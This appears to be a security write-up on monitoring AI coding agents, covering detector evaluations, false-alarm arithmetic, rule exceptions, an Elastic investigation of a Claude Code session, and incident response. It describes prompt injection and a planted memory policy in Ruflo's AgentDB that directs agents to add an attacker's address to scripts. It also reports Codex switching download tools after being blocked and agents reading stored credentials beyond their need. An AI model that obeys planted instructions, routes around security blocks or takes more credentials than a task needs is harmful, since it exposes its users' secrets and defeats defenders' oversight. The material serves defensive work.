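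Detectors using system calls and detectors using the agent's own records of prompts and tool calls worked well on different attacks. When a tampered tool secretly copied data into a log, detectors using system calls averaged an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.59 for those using the agent's records. For instructions planted in reference documents, system calls gave 0.70 and the agent's records gave 0.91. For injected shell commands, the case closest to remote code execution, each kind of evidence gave just over 0.8, and the two together gave 0.92. In all these tests, the detectors had already trained on the same types of attack.

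King and colleagues also applied detectors trained on Claude Code to a small runtime of their own with a different model. Three of the four still had an AUC above 0.84, but one fell to 0.66. That detector had relied on the number of temporary files, which Claude Code creates in every session and the other runtime often did not. A company that changes or updates its agent may therefore need to retrain its detector.

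The experiment was easier than everyday monitoring in some ways. Each session had its own new container, so the researchers knew exactly which events belonged to it, and the detectors evaluated the session only after it had ended. The study didn't cover agents inside code editors or agents that run continuously, such as OpenClaw.

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) compares the graph detector Unicorn, Falco, and a Forrest-style detector that flags unfamiliar sequences of six system calls on self-hosted agents. It measures false alarms on a separate set of natural workloads and includes harmless file changes as a control. Without that control, a detector that flagged every change an agent made to its own files could appear to catch every attack.

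Researchers have more often tested detectors on an agent's tool calls than on its processes. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined 11 evaluations of this kind. Eight included limited tests of whether a detector still worked when conditions changed, such as different tasks or a new style of prompt, and three did not test this.

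## Separating harmless agent activity from an attack, and responding

Outside these experiments, security software already raises alerts about coding agents, and an analyst has to interpret each one. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines a week of such alerts from Windows machines in June 2026, all triggered by processes descended from a coding agent.

### What agents set off

Of the alerts in which Sophos' software blocked something, 56.2% came from rules against credential access and 28.8% from rules against suspicious execution. Sophos counted machines instead of events, so an agent that set off the same rule 50 times on one laptop counted once.

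The most common credential rule blocks programs that decrypt the login data stored in a browser. GStack, a popular pack of add-on skills for coding agents, triggered it by decrypting this data to automate the browser. Sophos considers that almost certainly harmless but thinks blocking it was right. In another case, Claude Code was running with permission prompts switched off when it closed the browser and ran a script that read the browser's stored credentials.

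Codex behaved more like a human intruder. At 06:47:35 it tried to download the Python installer from Python's official website with `certutil`, the Windows certificate utility, and Sophos' software blocked the command. Codex tried again a second later, saving the file to a different place, and made several more attempts ten minutes after that. At 06:57:47 it switched to `bitsadmin`, another built-in Windows tool that can download files, and a different rule blocked that too. The installer was legitimate, but defenders have long treated a change of method after a block as a sign that a person is at the keyboard, and harmless agents now do this routinely.

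Sophos' percentages are shares of alerts, so they don't show the false alarm rate. To calculate that, Sophos would need the total number of harmless sessions and the number that set off an alert. The percentages also don't show how many alerts were attacks. Sophos calls the data a first pass.

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reports how often alerts about AI tools turn out to be attacks. The security company Intezer, where Fishbein works, reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from its customers, of which about 73,000 involved AI tools. Of these 73,000, 94.1% were legitimate activity, 5.8% were unsafe uses of AI, such as running an agent without permission prompts, and only 0.02%, or roughly 15 alerts, were real attacks. None of the confirmed attacks came from a company's own agent. They included phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait.

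These figures cover only activity that set off an alert, so they exclude attacks that Intezer's customers missed. Intezer's platform may also have closed some alerts by mistake. It automatically closed 81.7% of them but had judged only 79.8% to be benign. It therefore closed at least about 1,400 alerts that it had rated suspicious or malicious, without an analyst seeing them.

### Why most alerts are false

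Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions, of which 10 are hostile. Its detector catches 90% of the hostile sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any detector:

```
hostile sessions flagged         10 × 90%      =  9
harmless sessions flagged        99,990 × 1%   ≈  1,000
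share of alerts that are real    9 ÷ 1,009     ≈  0.9%
```

Fewer than one alert in a hundred comes from an attack, even though the detector classifies 99% of harmless sessions correctly. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, an analyst will spend about four working weeks finding nine attacks.

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of overlooking how rare attacks are. Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that this rarity makes the false alarm rate the main limit on a detector's usefulness. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a 2026 research survey, still counts the fallacy among the main causes of alert fatigue.

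For an alert to have an even chance of being real, the detector could flag only nine harmless sessions out of 99,990. That is a false alarm rate of about 0.009%, or one session in 11,000. Catching more attacks makes almost no difference:

| Detector | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, flags 1% of harmless sessions | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Catches 100%, flags 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
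| Catches 90%, flags 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
| Catches 90%, flags 0.009% | 9 | 9 | 50% |

Real security teams can face worse odds than this. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from one operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them were true attacks. In 49%, the rule had correctly detected the activity it was written to detect, but there was a legitimate business reason for that activity. Making the rule more accurate wouldn't remove those alerts. Many alerts about coding agents are of this kind, such as a correct alert that GStack has decrypted browser data.

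### Tuning the rules

Administrators usually handle such alerts by adding exceptions to the rules behind them. Fishbein considers this the most valuable step most security teams can take, and Intezer's data suggest it could remove many false alerts. The genuine installer for Claude's desktop app set off ransomware alerts at several companies. One rule at one customer produced 55% of all critical verdicts on Intezer's platform, because a developer's coding agent was setting up a shell environment.

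Sophos recommends adjusting some rules for known agents and leaving others as they are. The Hacker News suggests basing the exceptions on the parent process, the agent's working folder or the reputation of the site it downloads from. An exception that requires all three is narrower than one that requires any of them. For downloads like the one Codex attempted, it might look like this:

```
Rule:        a built-in Windows tool downloads a program
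Exception:   only if all of these are true
  ancestor       Codex, confirmed by its code signature
  saved to       the current project's folder
  source         Python's official website
```

The rule would still raise an alert if Codex downloaded a program from an unknown site, or if something other than Codex used the tool.

Checking the signature matters because anyone can give a program a trusted name. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a large public collection of detection rules. Of the exceptions based on a file's path, 64.1% would apply to any program with the right filename, even one without special privileges. Another 33.0% named a protected folder, which an attacker could write to only with extra privileges. Even an exception based on the signature would be too broad for Gemini CLI, because the signature belongs to Node.

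Exceptions also tend to outlast the reason for them. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran counted 1,642 occasions when SigmaHQ's maintainers added exceptions and 304 when they removed them, and estimate that 86.7% of exceptions are still in force three years after being added. Exceptions lasted just as long in rules that were the only ones covering a particular attack technique. The counts are approximate, because the method for finding exceptions was right about 83% of the time when checked by hand, but that error is too small to explain the imbalance. An administrator adding an exception for a coding agent could give it an expiry date, especially since agents change so often.

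Credential access and persistence (arranging for a program to start again later) are different, because an agent can do real damage through them with no attacker involved. Fishbein describes an agent that needed a single token but wrote every secret in the Mac's keychain, its built-in password store, to a temporary file. The Hacker News advises against giving agents blanket access to stored credentials. Sophos' software blocked Cursor from writing a script to the Windows Startup folder, which an exception for Cursor would have allowed. Sophos could not tell what the script was for.

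Agents need some credential access to work, which makes harmless activity harder to distinguish from an attack. Elastic notes that Claude Code, for example, is documented as reading its own login token from the keychain. It records such events as "building blocks", which give context to other alerts but do not count as incidents by themselves. This keeps the evidence without requiring analysts to check each event.

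### The case against trusting an agent

The main objection to exceptions is that they also help an attacker who steers a trusted agent. The AI Now Institute showed that prompt injection could make agents from Anthropic and OpenAI run malicious code when a user had asked them to check third-party software for security problems. In such an attack, the agent's signature and place in the process tree are genuine, so an exception based only on those two facts would hide the attack.

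A narrow exception lets an attacker do much less. The one above permits a download from a single reputable site into the project's folder. If the attacker then tries to read the browser's credentials or add a startup entry, this still raises an alert because the rules for those actions have no exceptions.

That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't cover an attacker who wants to change the project itself, which the agent is allowed to do. It also doesn't help much when the trusted site is a public registry where anyone can upload a package. An exception should therefore stop the alert but keep the event, so investigators can still find the download later.

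Companies can also reduce the number of exceptions they need. Agents running without permission prompts were the main risk in Intezer's data and the largest source of false alarms. The Hacker News points out that administrators can disable this mode in Claude Code through managed settings. If a company allows the mode, a rule such as Elastic's *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* can at least show who is using it. Fishbein also recommends running agents in a container or virtual machine, which makes it easier to tell the agent's actions from the user's.

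### A session with two explanations

In July 2026, Elastic investigated a coding-agent session on a developer's Mac. Analysts reached the machine in two ways: one search began with a domain that had a bad reputation, and another with a group of related alerts, including one for persistence. Both led to the same Claude Code session on 23 July. The analysts then worked back through the previous days:

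| Date | What the records showed | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Malware alerts about VPN and tunnel programs | Commercial VPN programs often cause such alerts |
| 21 July | A Python script contacted an analytics service | The requests appeared to retrieve data, not send it out |
| 21 July | The standard utility `cat` wrote to Claude Code's memory file | The agent was updating its own notes |
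| 22 July | Many more alerts about agents starting child processes | Routine development work |
| 23 July | Logins through public tunnels, and new startup entries | The developer wanted remote access to a local program |

The 23 July session used options that reduced the number of approval prompts. A shell running under Claude Code repeatedly requested a login page until the page responded, then submitted a username and password and retrieved a spending summary. The page's address belonged to a free tunnel service, which gives a program on someone's computer a temporary public web address.

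The session also opened a tunnel through Cloudflare, another provider, and installed several LaunchAgents, the files that tell macOS to start programs automatically. Their names suggested that they kept a local dashboard and its tunnels running. One was a watchdog that ran every 60 seconds.

These events fit a developer who asked Claude Code to make a dashboard available remotely and test that it worked, but an analyst could easily have taken them for an intrusion. Malware also contacts a server repeatedly until it gets an answer, and attackers use tunnels and startup entries to keep their access. The script's status messages also contained the Russian word for "check", which might have led someone to attribute the activity to a foreign group.

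Elastic concluded that the session deserved a high severity rating but was not confirmed malware. That seems right, because even under the harmless explanation, a private administration page was on the public internet and a password was visible in the process records.

Weak or missing evidence left several things uncertain. The domain's bad reputation proved little, because attackers and developers use the same free tunnel services. The script discarded the responses to its login checks. The records lacked the tunnel program's arguments, so Elastic had to reconstruct the likely command. Elastic does not report asking the developer, who could probably have said at once whether the dashboard was theirs. The prompts in the agent's log might then have shown whether the developer or a planted instruction asked for the tunnel.

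No single rule covered the whole session, so Elastic advises analysts to reconstruct the sequence before judging any one event. Combining alerts also helps with the base-rate problem. Suppose that, in the invented example, two rules each catch 90% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless sessions. If their errors are independent, about 8 hostile sessions and 10 harmless ones will trigger both rules, so nearly half of those sessions will be attacks. In practice the errors are often related. Publishing a dashboard can trigger a network rule and a persistence rule for the same harmless reason, as may have happened here.

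### Responding to a likely attack

A company can't rebuild a machine for every one of 1,000 false alerts. The analyst can usually start by asking the developer and reading the session's prompts, and go further if those don't explain the activity. Synack's *RufRoot Exposed the Hidden AI Agent Attack Surface* lists the traditional response to remote code execution: isolate the system, patch it, replace exposed credentials, investigate, and rebuild where necessary. For an agent, a sensible order is:

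1. **Contain the process tree.** Disconnect the machine from everything except the security team's tools, then pause the agent and all its descendants. Stopping only the agent can leave its children running, and a watchdog like the one on the developer's Mac may restart whatever the analyst stops.
2. **Preserve the records.** Copy the process events, the agent's logs and prompts, its settings and its stored memory to another machine. If the agent ran in a container, save the container's files before anyone replaces it.
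3. **Search the vulnerable window.** Look for unexpected child processes, files and connections from the time when the agent had a known flaw. If the attack used a planted prompt and no known flaw, start from when the agent first read the suspicious material.
4. **Check startup entries and scheduled jobs.** These include the Windows Startup folder, LaunchAgents and cron jobs, as well as the agent's own hooks, skills and local MCP servers. Labels like AgentLoupe's can connect a delayed job to the session that created it.
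5. **Rotate credentials.** Revoke every key and token the agent could read, including those in environment variables, which attackers copied from Langflow servers. Issue the new ones from a clean machine and keep them off the old one, where the attacker's code could steal them again.
6. **Rebuild.** Start from a clean system image with the fixed version of the agent, and restore only files that someone has checked.

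If an attacker is already using a stolen key, the company should revoke it immediately, even if this interrupts the investigation, because disconnecting the laptop doesn't stop someone from using the key elsewhere.

### Where the vulnerable window ends

Microsoft treats the vulnerable window as ending when the administrator installs the fixed version, but it is safer to count it as ending when the agent restarts and loads the new code. Each copy of a framework on a laptop has its own window. If a fix later disappears, as one did from Claude Code, a second window begins.

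Some effects of an attack also appear after the window has closed. A script that an attacker saved in the Startup folder an hour before the update would still run at the next sign-in, on a fully patched machine. Each search therefore begins when someone installed the vulnerable version, but they end at different times:

| What to look for | Search until |
|---|---|
| Unexpected child processes of the agent | The fixed version is running |
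| Startup entries, scheduled jobs and the programs they start | The machine is contained |
| Connections to unfamiliar addresses | The machine is contained |
| Use of the agent's keys from other places | The company has revoked the keys |
| Changes to the agent's stored memory | Someone has checked or replaced the memory |

A search that finds no sign of an attack doesn't rule one out. If the agent held valuable keys and outsiders could reach it, replacing the keys anyway is a small burden compared with missing an attack.

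### Ruflo's memory

An agent's stored memory needs its own check because a patched program can keep using data that an attacker changed before the patch. Ruflo, formerly called Claude Flow, is an open-source platform that coordinates groups of agents for Claude Code and Codex. It keeps patterns from past work in a database called AgentDB, which influences what its agents produce in later sessions.

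Researchers at Noma Security found that Ruflo's default Docker setup exposed its MCP interface to other machines without requiring a login. Anyone who could reach the interface could call 233 tools, including one that ran shell commands, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Ruflo Flaw Lets Attackers Spawn Rogue AI Swarms*. Ruflo's command blocklist didn't apply to requests made through that interface.

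In *RufRoot*, Callahan (2026) describes Noma's demonstration on a rented server. The researchers ran commands, copied the keys for several AI providers and used those keys to start their own agents. They also added a fake compliance policy to AgentDB, instructing the AI to include a web address they controlled in every deployment script it wrote. Installing the fixed version of Ruflo does not remove that policy, because the database keeps its entries across updates.

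Process monitoring could have recorded the original shell commands, but it would be much less useful in later sessions, when the agent would read its memory and write a script, as it normally does. The damage would happen when somebody ran the script, possibly on a different machine months later.

Noma reported the flaw on 30 June 2026, and Ruflo's maintainer merged a fix within hours. Version 3.16.3 makes the interface listen only on localhost by default, requires a token before anyone can open it to the network, and leaves the shell tool off unless the owner enables it. MITRE's *Ruflo* (2026), the official record of the flaw, includes a CISA assessment from 9 July that lists no known exploitation. The poisoned memory was therefore a demonstration, but the owner of an exposed server would still have to check for it.

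The recommended steps in SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026) are to replace the AI providers' keys, audit the memory for tampering, and rebuild the containers from a clean image. Rebuilding alone is not enough, because reconnecting the old database restores the planted entries.

An owner with a backup from before the server was exposed can compare it with the current memory and read everything added since. An unfamiliar web address in a policy is fairly easy to spot, but a bad coding habit that the attacker presented as a lesson from earlier work would be much harder to recognise. Agents also often write legitimate notes in ways that look odd, and the `cat` command on the developer's Mac may have been an example. If nobody can vouch for the newer entries, the safest choice is to restore the backup, or to start with an empty memory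 if there isn't one. The agents will lose what they have learned since.
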